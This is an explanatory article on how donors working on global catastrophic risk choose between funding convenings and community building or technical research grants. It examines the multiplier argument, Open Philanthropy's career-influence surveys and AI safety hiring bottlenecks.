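# Funding meetings or research: how donors working on global catastrophic risk choose between community building and technical grants

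## What convenings and technical grants are, and who pays for them

Global catastrophic risks are risks of severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide. Philanthropists who work on them worry mostly about advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They can pay for the work itself or for bringing together and training the people who might do it. Suppose a foundation has $500,000 left in its yearly budget and receives two proposals that would each cost that much. A small events team wants to run a three-day conference for biologists, engineers and officials who work on pandemic prevention or might move into it. A university laboratory wants to spend two years working on a sensor that detects unfamiliar viruses in sewage.

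The laboratory will give the foundation something to inspect, even if that is only an account of why the sensor failed. The conference will produce conversations, a few of which may lead to a collaboration, a job or a new laboratory. The case for funding the conference rests on the multiplier argument that money spent bringing in other people can yield more work than the same money spent on the work itself.

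### The terms

Funders differ a little on where a *global catastrophic risk* begins. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, a fund page from the large American grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the organisation spoke of risks "which could endanger billions of people". A pandemic that wrecked trade but killed few people would count under the newer wording but might not under the older one.

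*Community building* is spending that aims to increase the number, skill or coordination of people working on a problem. Funders also call it capacity building or field-building. One example is BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety and had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

A *convening* is a funded gathering, such as a conference, workshop, retreat or summit, held so that people can meet. It is one form of community building. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* lists two very different convenings among past grants. One is EA Global, a conference series for people interested in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. The other is a single workshop on using AI to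 improve how people form beliefs.

A *technical research grant* pays a named person or team to do a defined piece of research. Coefficient paid Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that evaluators run on AI models before release. Outside AI, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* records $3.43m in funding to the nonprofit SecureBio for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to spot new pathogens early.

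The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant, and the grant's effect is the difference between that and what did happen. If a biologist meets the head of a laboratory at the conference and later joins the laboratory, her move is an effect of the conference only if she would not have joined anyway. Research grants raise the same problem. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, whether AI safety organisations such as the research nonprofit Redwood Research would exist without philanthropy. Redwood had received $36m from Coefficient the previous November. Berger replied that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That may well be right, but it is a claim about philanthropy as a whole, and it comes from the grantmaker. Coefficient's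 own effect is smaller if another donor would have provided some or all of the money.

A *marginal grant* is the next grant a funder would make if it had more money. If a foundation has already funded the ten best conferences it knows of, a new donor's money goes to the eleventh, and the results of the first ten are weak evidence of how good it will be. Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually find them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. This compares those grants with the last ones Good Ventures would make, not its average grant. The estimate comes from an appeal to new donors that shows no calculation.

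### Grants that are both at once

Many grants fall somewhere between a convening and a technical grant. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors in AI safety, trains people by having them do research, so a participant's paper is both a research result and a by-product of training. The Research Scholars Program at the Future of Humanity Institute supported early-career researchers in global catastrophic risk. Coefficient lists it among programmes and events, though a funder could just as reasonably have recorded it as research. A grant for a shared office pays for working space for people whose salaries come from elsewhere, and also gives them the chance to talk to the people at neighbouring desks.

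General support is even harder to classify as convening or technical funding, because the recipient decides how to spend it. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support* reproduces the record of two grants from December 2022, totalling $11.425m, to a federation of organisations that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy filed these grants under capacity building, and filed $264,000 of general support for the MIT Media Lab under biosecurity. These labels identify the programme that paid, but not whether the money went on salaries, experiments or meetings.

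Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is a call for community-building proposals. It is not primarily for direct work, meaning research or policy work, but the programme's staff expect many of its grants to include both components. A donor who is unsure whether a proposal is research or community building can ask what would count as failure. If a fellowship's fellows publish nothing but all take jobs in the field, it has failed as research and succeeded as community building, so a funder should know beforehand which of the two it is paying for.

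### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have supplied most of its money. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that other donors had contributed over $200m in 2025 and that the new name marked the organisation's shift to having many donors. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its giving in 2025 at over $1bn, more than 50% up on the year before, and Smith reports that it is on track to give $2bn in 2026. These totals include global health and farm animal welfare, so they are a poor guide to spending on catastrophic risk.

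Most of Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risk sits in two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness. A third, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, supports cross-cutting and foundational work outside those two areas, including community building (networks, career support and field-building). Coefficient Giving says this third fund has made more than 250 grants, worth more than $400m.

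The $400m also covers academic research and research fellowships, and the other two funds' fields have community building of their own, so it is not the total for community building. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, sorts the organisation's AI grants under three aims: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards, and capacity. Conferences and workshops for new research fields come under capacity, and a $40m call for technical research comes under safeguards. The biosecurity team's call for proposals in spring 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* carried, similarly asked for both work on protective equipment and clean air and projects to bring more people into the field. The team expected to direct over $100m during the year.

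In 2025 the present fund's predecessor, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, reported more than 1,270 grants totalling more than $440m, or roughly $350,000 a grant. The present fund's figures average about $1.6m a grant. Coefficient has evidently changed which grants it counts, so adding the two totals or treating them as a series would be misleading.

Someone who wants to run a conference can apply to Coefficient Giving's open call for programmes and events. The call covers conferences, workshops, retreats, seminars, courses, scholarships, fellowships, internships, residencies and visitor programmes, online or in person, for people at any career stage. Eligible subjects include effective altruism, global catastrophic risk, biosecurity, forecasting and the use of AI to improve reasoning. Past grants went to Condor Camp, a summer programme for Brazilian students, and Future Forum,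 a conference for several communities interested in emerging technology. Organisers of one-off events and standing organisations can apply at any time, and Coefficient Giving expects to decide most applications within three months. It prefers organisers of AI-focused events to use its separate AI capacity call, but says the choice of form is unlikely to affect the result.

### The other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, has focused in recent rounds on making AI go well, including through technical safety and policy. Astral Codex Ten reported that in 2026 the fund also began trying smaller tracks for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement.

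EA Funds pools donations and has specialists choose the grants. It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35m in total and about $43,000 each on average. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1m and expects most grants to stay below $150,000. It will support technical safety, governance and field-building, but will take biosecurity and nuclear projects only if they involve AI, so small projects on pandemics or nuclear war that don't involve AI will have one fewer place to apply. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* lists a separate Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund among the four funds EA Funds now runs.

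The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds 26% of OpenAI, could be a far larger donor than any of these. It gave away about $7.6m in 2024. In spring 2026, Observer valued its stake at around $130bn and reported that it planned to spend at least $1bn that year, after pledging $25bn across health and "AI resilience". AI resilience covers model safety and preparedness for biological threats, but also the safety of AI tools for young users.

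All four funders' totals combine community building and research, and neither the funders nor the press reports separate the two. A donor who wanted the split would have to go through the grants individually and decide how to count MATS. The closest figure for the size of the field comes from a 2025 comparison by Coefficient, which put climate philanthropy at $9–15bn in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450m to $750m for AI safety.

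### Money from AI company shares

A good deal of that funding has come from one couple's Facebook fortune, and the next fortunes may come from AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in an essay that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370bn in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners spend a tenth of their assets each year, they will spend "$40-ish billion" a year, as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that this was a modelled projection that depended on both listings, and that nobody had committed the money.

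The projection multiplies two uncertain numbers, the value of the assets and the share that donors spend each year. Berger had discussed both in July with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, at an event that became Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger thought $400bn and 10% reasonable as orders of magnitude, but warned that both depend on the valuations of two volatile companies. Reich pointed out that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5% a year. He also worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor a tax deduction at once and set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. (Berger was less worried, since he understood their average payout to be around 20% a year. Reich answered that averages hide the accounts that sit untouched.)

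The amount available each year depends on the spending rate. At 5%, the minimum payout for American private foundations, $400bn provides $20bn a year, and at 1.5% it provides $6bn. Reich also saw a case for a higher rate, because donors who expect AI to bring general abundance within 10 or 20 years have a reason to spend before then.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share raised $81.3bn, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

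Little of this money can reach a conference or a laboratory yet. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until mid-May 2027, and the co-founders up to 365 days. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The sums also depend on the share price. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the price had fallen below its listing level by 24 November and that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. As for the other condition, neither The Tech Portal nor KSL reports an OpenAI listing, and Berger tied roughly half of the expected money to the OpenAI Foundation.

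Some funders have already changed their giving because of what they expect other donors to do. In July, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175m to $1bn, partly because it expected more donors to follow. EA Funds wants a similar increase in funding for AI.

No one knows how much of the new money will go to catastrophic risk. Berger expects far less than half to follow the advice of organisations like his, and the Anthropic donors are individuals with their own priorities, from global health to animal welfare. But even a small share would be large for this field. One percent of $40bn is $400m a year, nearly as much as the low estimate of all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024.

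## The case funders make for building the community

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the multiplier argument. Bergal works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, which gave away over $150m in 2025. She imagines someone with a little spare time, who could spend it on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. If the friend agrees, the first person has nearly doubled their lifetime contribution. Bergal calls this the naive case because it depends on how good the direct work would have been and on how easily people like the friend change course.

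A donor spends money rather than spare time. For a donor the argument needs four premises:

1. The field is short of able people.
2. Spending can bring in people who would not otherwise have come.
3. Those people do useful work once they arrive.
4. Bringing them in costs less than paying for the same work directly.

All four have to be true at once. If a programme costs $1m and ten participants go on to join the field, but nine would have joined anyway, the donor has paid $1m to add one person to the field. If that person then takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled, the grant has achieved almost nothing.

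### Shortage, usefulness and cost

Funders have said for years that people are scarce. Coefficient Giving says that relatively few people research catastrophic risks or work full-time to prevent them. Claire Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, wrote that most of the projects she cared about were held back by a lack of suitable people who shared their aims. (Longtermists give great weight to how the far future goes, and Zabel's team paid for growth in the number of people working on that basis, mostly on catastrophic risks.)

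Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants despite the shortage. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains that only a small fraction of applicants have what employers want, and those few tend to get several offers. The gap between the best candidate and the next best is often large. On this account, a programme helps if it produces someone an employer would rank first, but adding a hundred weak applicants does little.

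On whether recruits do useful work, a commenter on Bergal's post cited an analysis by MATS of its own former participants. It found 49% working or interning on AI alignment or control (making AI systems do what people intend, or limiting the damage if they don't) and another 29% doing alignment research independently. Another commenter thought most current alignment work useless, which, if true, counts against research grants at least as much as against recruiting researchers. A third asked what happens to the work that recruits leave behind, such as feeding the homeless or public health. One reply mentioned two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk, but that doesn't answer the question. The multiplier argument counts all of a recruit's new work as a gain, when the gain is only the difference between that work and the good they were already doing.

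The premise about cost has the least support. Bergal says she has no "rigorous method" for comparing direct work with capacity building, and offers her intuitions and those of some colleagues. When she joined in 2021, she divided her time equally between technical AI safety grants and capacity-building grants. She later moved to capacity building full-time, partly because she thought that team was several times more effective, maybe ten times. She now thinks the technical opportunities are significantly better than they were then, but does not give an updated ratio.

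Her boldest claim is that many of the marginal hires at larger organisations, including Redwood, the think tank RAND and Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. 80,000 Hours agrees, and reports that leaders across the field broadly do too. It gives the example of IAPS, an AI policy institute that received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship. IAPS was also advertising for someone to help run the fellowship, and heard from only a few qualified people.

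The researchers Bergal consulted were supportive but more guarded. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, didn't know how many such hires could start an organisation, though he thought those who could should strongly consider it. He saw Redwood and MATS as two philosophies for getting more safety research done, and found it "very unclear" which was better. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wanted researchers to spend more of their time on capacity building, which wouldn't require anyone to leave research. Everyone Bergal quotes in support works at Coefficient or at Redwood, which Coefficient funds. Coefficient also funds 80,000 Hours. Their agreement carries some weight because they know the programmes well, but it is not independent.

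Saving time is also different from saving money, which matters a lot to a donor who has only money to give. By 2022 Zabel's team put the time of skilled, committed people ahead of cost in most cases. She thought scholarships and similar direct payments did less good per dollar than funding career advisers, but could do more per hour of staff time. She wrote that the team would ideally have a rate it trusted for converting hours to dollars. Without one, a programme can have a large multiplier in hours and a small one in dollars.

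80,000 Hours has estimated how many AI safety careers BlueDot Impact's courses have produced. BlueDot has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. If its courses made each of those 1,000 around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. The 10% is an assumption, but even at 1% the courses would have produced the equivalent of about ten careers, more than the seven the staff could have had in direct work. Even an effect that small would justify the staff's time, at least if the recruits are about as able as the staff. The calculation leaves out the cost of the courses, the work of facilitators who aren't on the staff, and the other programmes that the same people attended.

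### The 2020 survey

The true figure for a programme like BlueDot could be 10%, 1% or nothing, depending on how much such programmes change careers. The main published evidence comes from two surveys by the funder itself, Open Philanthropy. It ran the first between September and November 2020. Eli Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) that the aim was to learn what had brought promising people into longtermist work, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants.

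Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community building and several other fields to recommend people with especially valuable careers ahead of them, preferably people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. One guideline was that advisers should be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person permanently barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each of them $200. Of these, 217 replied, though the form probably took about three hours. Among the respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities (Rose 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*).

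In the survey's opening questions, which were open-ended, respondents listed anything since they were about 11 that had raised their expected good effect on the world above that of peers with similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. Only after answering these questions, they saw a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing, and groups or forums, nearly all connected with effective altruism, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. A rating of "slightly helped" added 1 point to an item's score, "helped" added 3 and "helped a lot" added 10, while the equivalent ratings for hindrance subtracted the same amounts. Respondents could use the top rating three times. Finally, they named the three items on the list that had helped most.

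Open Philanthropy built four measures of credit from these answers: the share of top-four factors, the share of people who mentioned an item at all, the share of points, and the share of top-three choices. When one answer named two things, the analysts usually split the credit equally. For example, they counted coaching from 80,000 Hours as half a listing for the organisation and half for the coach. Advisers also assigned every respondent a weight, their best guess at the value of that person's career, and the analysts calculated each measure with and without the weights.

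The respondents gave 867 top factors. Roughly 45–50% clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas and communities, and the rest included medical school and a respondent's mother. Among the 34 listed items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writing 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Most of the credit given to the Centre for Effective Altruism was for its conferences, EA Global and the smaller EAGx events. On the one measure that allowed the comparison, direct contact with particular people received about 30% of the credit, compared with 40% for organisations. This is encouraging for funders of meetings, but the published results don't show how many of those people the respondents met at one.

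Local and student groups ranked highest when respondents answered without being shown a list. Rose found that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the points for groups, or 53% after weighting. A fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and some said that running the group had drawn them further in. A new group at another university may do the same for its organisers but much less for its members.

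Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts were more than 100 times as effective as the rest. The survey suggested a smaller spread, with the best items receiving about 40 times as many points as the worst and no item receiving more than 10% of the total. These scores don't account for size or cost, so an organisation with a large budget could rank first and still be poor value for money.

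Zabel cites research of this kind as one reason her team began to spend less time judging whether grants were good enough and more time creating new ones. The team's commitments rose from about $26m in 2020 to about $60m in 2021.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and of research and policy organisations. Bergal reports that 60% of them, again without a prompt, named a programme or organisation that her team was funding among the top four influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%). Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on AI risk reached many people free of charge, was named by 11%.

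80,000 Hours gives the figure as "over 60%", apparently from the same survey, and uses it as its main numerical evidence that the field would have grown much less without paid effort.

The 60% is the share of people who gave at least one of their four places to something the team funded. Their other three places may have gone to a parent, a book or a friend, so the figure doesn't measure the team's share of the credit. University groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences together account for 186 answers, or 14% of the 1,316 there would have been if every respondent had filled all four places. This suggests that funded programmes often played some part in these careers, usually alongside several other influences.

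### What the surveys leave open

Both surveys asked people who had entered the field or were on their way into it. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories", and says they reveal little about people who started on this path and then left it, or who might have started under other conditions. The missing leavers matter less to a donor who wants to know the cost of a recruit, because a programme's budget already includes what it spent on them. The donor can divide that budget by the number of people who entered the field because of the programme. The more serious gap is that nobody surveyed comparable people who never attended anything. If equally keen students without a local group enter the field just as often, the group has added nobody to the field, even if its former members praise it.

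Rose answers that the survey was one input among many and that such people are rare. He thinks a funder should know about anything that even five respondents say meaningfully affected them. That is reasonable for a funder deciding where to look next, but such reports don't give a success rate.

The way respondents were chosen for the 2020 survey probably inflates the credit that events and organisations received, even if everyone answered honestly. Advisers recommended people they knew, and people who go to conferences and join groups are easier to know. Some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list of 34. Open Philanthropy points to its response rate of about 89%, which limits the bias from people who declined to answer but not from people who were never invited. For the 2023 survey, Bergal says her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, some of them through organisations that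 do capacity building themselves. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but she doesn't say how, or what the 60% becomes after the correction.

Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was running the 2020 survey, and their answers were not anonymous to it. Open Philanthropy had funded many of the items on the list and might one day fund the respondents. It ranked first or second when people answered from the list but 13th or 15th when they answered unprompted, and it advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking. It also checked 50 respondents in detail. About 20% of them had named one organisation, work or group as a top factor in their lives, then preferred a different one when they saw the list, even though it hadn't been among their top factors. Open Philanthropy responded by giving all four measures about equal weight. This helps if the measures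 have different errors, but averaging won't remove the error if people tend to credit what they like on every question.

The counterfactual is even harder to establish, because respondents can only guess at it. In the 2020 survey, they were told not to worry about it while brainstorming, and that a later question would cover whether another event would have had a similar effect. None of the four published measures uses the answers to that question.

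Bergal collected personal stories by asking people which influences had been the most important or counterfactual. Some people describe a decisive influence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed his research agenda and found his first colleagues. Others were already heading towards this work and describe getting there sooner. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient, guesses that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety saved "like six months or something", though it also led to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker there, says he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell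 (2026) credits organisations like Coefficient with a strong record of starting careers that would not otherwise have happened, though his own career seems to have depended less on such help.

The distinction greatly changes estimates of a programme's impact. If a researcher will spend 20 years in the field, a programme that truly recruited her has added 20 years of work, while one that brought her in six months early has added half a year. That is a 40-fold difference, but a survey that asks for "top influences" records both effects in the same way. Bringing people in sooner would be worth relatively more if the work could matter only in the next few years. Bergal says she picked the stories to give a flavour of the data, so they can't show how common each kind of effect is.

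A last difficulty is that several programmes can claim credit for the same person. One of Bergal's stories comes from Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind who was fairly sure as a student that he would go into finance. He mentions a piece of online fiction he read at 14, a summer programme, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours, three internships and a mentor at Anthropic.

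*Thoughts on the meta trap* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which five organisations each spend $1,000 on Alice, who then does an extra $2,000 worth of good. If she needed all five to keep from dropping out, each can correctly claim to have turned $1,000 into $2,000, even though together they spent $5,000.

The return on a donor's grant depends on who pays for the other programmes. If the other four are going ahead regardless, a donor who rescues the fifth gets $2,000 for $1,000. A funder that pays for all five has to count Alice once, against the total cost. Coefficient is often in that position, since it funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the conferences and many university groups. The 2020 survey partly deals with this double counting, because three of its four measures divide a fixed total of credit, so two programmes can't both get all of it. The fourth measure, the share of people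 who mentioned an item, can still count the same person for any number of programmes. But the published results don't compare that credit with each programme's cost.

### The meta trap

Peter Wildeford (2015), then writing as Peter Hurford, had given the warning in that essay's title earlier, in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*. He feared a movement that gets very good at expanding but does little of the work it was expanding for. As a student, he had joked about a "Club Club" whose meetings would all be about recruiting members.

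One of Wildeford's two worries was about plans that depend on a long chain of steps. He described a plan to pay someone to find volunteer mentors for new university groups, which would recruit students, who would graduate and give money to effective charities. He had funded a version of it himself. Each step could add leverage, but it also adds a way for the plan to fail. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole chain works about a third of the time, so a successful plan would have to produce more than three times the benefit of direct work to break even.

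*Thoughts on the meta trap* replies that the chain usually branches, so a body that supports many groups is unlikely to see all of them fail. The essay treats exaggeration, which also multiplies, as the bigger concern. If each of three organisations in a chain overstates its results by half, the one at the top overstates its final effect more than threefold. Targets can also encourage the wrong behaviour at each level. A student group judged on how many people sign a giving pledge can use free food and a little social pressure to collect pledges that soon lapse.

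His other worry was that recruits would become recruiters, and so on without end. A funder can check for this by looking at what recruits do next, and in AI safety they mostly go into research. 80,000 Hours reports that most participants in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains students to run AI safety groups, have gone on to pursue research roles. Kairos, which runs the fellowship, and the research centre Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and around 300 fellows of other kinds. If Bergal persuaded some researchers to become organisers, the field would still be far from becoming Club Club. Wildeford didn't think effective altruism had fallen into the trap in 2015 either, and was aiming to give half of his donations to projects of this kind.

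He also argues that good direct work recruits people, a point that is more awkward for funders today. GiveWell had put little effort into outreach and a great deal into its research, and the research attracted donors, including a large foundation. Zabel came to a similar view, partly because of her team's research into what had influenced people. A good idea can open several questions for others to work on, and a new research organisation creates jobs for people who aren't ready to found one. So research grants have a multiplier too, and a comparison that credits recruits only to community building undervalues research.

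The average multiplier is also a poor guide to the value of the next grant. Organisations that recruit tend to run many activities, and additional money usually goes to the least productive of them. Zabel thought that the best tenth of her team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even though all of them had met the team's standard for funding.

### Whether people would have come anyway

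According to estimates that 80,000 Hours uses, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours doesn't think the field would have grown nearly as much without people paid to build it, though it accepts that language models caused some of the growth. AI became much better known over the same years, and a sceptic can say that students who talk to a chatbot every day and read about AI's dangers in the newspaper don't need a funder to interest them in the subject.

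The survey it relies on can't settle this, because according to Bergal its 2023 answers mainly reflect what influenced people from 2020 to 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. She warns against treating the answers as up to date. She also thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly.

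That change could push the multiplier either way. More of the people in any course or conference would now have found the field on their own, which lowers the effect per participant. But there are also far more people who already worry about AI and don't know how to get a job working on it. 80,000 Hours argues that organisers no longer have to start from scratch with these people, and could move many of them with good arguments and practical help. Bergal's stories partly fit this argument. Max Nadeau, who now works on technical grants at Coefficient, had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working on the problem until he met people at university who were. It is unclear whether public interest alone would lead him to the field today, when AI is in the news every week.

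In early 2022, Zabel wrote that she would be much more pessimistic about her team's work if there were no early signs of faster growth in the community within a year or two. AI safety has grown a great deal since then, but the boom in AI began within months, so we can't tell from a rising headcount how much of the growth came from the team's grants. A better test would compare applicants of similar promise who got a place on a programme with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many of each were working in the field a few years later.

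## Working out what the field lacks and how much time it has

A donor needs to find a field's *bottleneck*, the input whose shortage limits its output at a given time, before choosing between the two kinds of grant. The multiplier argument starts from a shortage of able people, but a field can be short of other things. Suppose five laboratories that work on pandemic detection already have more good applicants than they can pay. A conference that sends them more applicants achieves little, while a research grant that pays a salary puts a scientist to work within months. If the laboratories have money for salaries but can't find anyone to hire, the conference is probably the better use of the donor's money.

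### Signs of a shortage

A funder can look for a different sign of each possible shortage.

| What may be short | What a funder would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Training programmes have fewer good applicants than places | Courses, student groups and introductory conferences; a research grant does little |
| Experienced researchers | Senior posts stay open for months while juniors apply in hundreds | A workshop for experts from neighbouring fields, or a research grant large enough to attract one |
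| Mentors | Programmes reject strong applicants because nobody can supervise them | A research grant that pays for supervision; most conferences only take up mentors' time |
| Founders and managers | Funders describe projects they want and nobody proposes them | Retreats and incubators for founders; a research grant rarely helps |
| Organisations able to hire | Heads of groups can name people they would hire if they had the budget | A research grant or general support; a convening does little |
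| Good research questions | Capable researchers keep proposing versions of the same few projects | A small workshop on the problem, or an exploratory research grant |
| Coordination | Groups duplicate work, or wait for a result that another group already has | A convening |
| Money | A funder has approved more proposals than it can pay for | Whichever kind of grant the unfunded proposals ask for |

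The number of applicants per training place is the easiest of these signs to get and to misread. It measures interest, and people who expect rejection inflate it by applying to many programmes at once. It also doesn't explain why a programme stays small. To find out, a donor can ask the organisers what they would run out of next if someone paid for 20 more places. If they answer "mentors", paying for more places won't help much.

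A shortage of mentors also makes it more important to count the time a conference takes from them. An event that brings 30 senior researchers together for three days uses 90 days of their time, which may be worth more to the field than the money spent on the venue and flights.

### AI safety has many applicants and few supervisors

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. For 2022, the same author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The number of technical staff fitted a growth rate of 21% a year.

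These figures are rough guesses based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published output. One commenter noticed that the list included the same organisation twice. Another noticed that each update had raised the estimates for earlier years, and calculated from this that the current count might be 50–100% too low.

Even so, programmes are forecast to train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, far more than the number of new posts these figures imply. Growth of 21% on 600 technical staff is about 130 new posts a year, or 250 if there are really twice as many staff. That would be 8 to 16 fellows for every new post. The real ratio must be lower, because some people do two or three fellowships, departing staff leave vacancies, and some fellows work alone or at universities. The field may also be growing faster now than its long-run trend. But these estimates would have to be badly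 wrong for the field to lack people who want to start in technical research.

Acceptance rates suggest the same. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 fellowship and 126 offers, or 5.7%. In the last stage, mentors reviewed 804 applicants and ranked only 189. Pivotal, a similar research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% and says comparable programmes accept 1–5%. Less selective routes include SPAR, a remote mentorship programme that in autumn 2025 matched 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six or more.

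The larger problem comes after training. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, and concluded that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and promising juniors can't get the experience that would make them employable. Some larger organisations could train people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Teichman describes the work as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. But MATS exists to train juniors, so it had little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for organisations to take them on.

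Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wrote in a comment on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the programme accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. These figures complicate the claim that the field has no spare mentors. Either most of the would-be mentors were not good enough, or MATS was short of something else, such as money, space or staff. A donor considering a grant to a training programme should ask which explanation is right.

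The employers Teichman spoke to rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. Some said that even a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A three-day conference can't provide that evidence, but it can introduce people who then decide to work together, so a conference meant to help with hiring should probably lead to some joint work.

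### Unfilled posts

Teichman's *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with heads of organisations and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person.

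Some of that caution is justified. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But one senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals came to the interviews through an earlier article about the same problem, so they are likely to be more frustrated than the average applicant.

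If employers can't tell who is good, more applicants make their task harder. A donor could pay for better work trials or for a recruiter shared by several small organisations, neither of which is a conference or a research project. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier essay by someone who had just started one, argues instead that existing organisations can't expand fast enough to use the available talent, so the field needs new ones.

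### Too many researchers, or the wrong ones

In August 2025, Chris Clay made the best-known complaint about the balance of training. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for people who did not want to be researchers. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. Clay argues that people who would excel in government or at running an organisation either fail to get in as researchers or get in and end up doing work that isn't what they do best. Clay spent about 30 hours on the question and found very little data.

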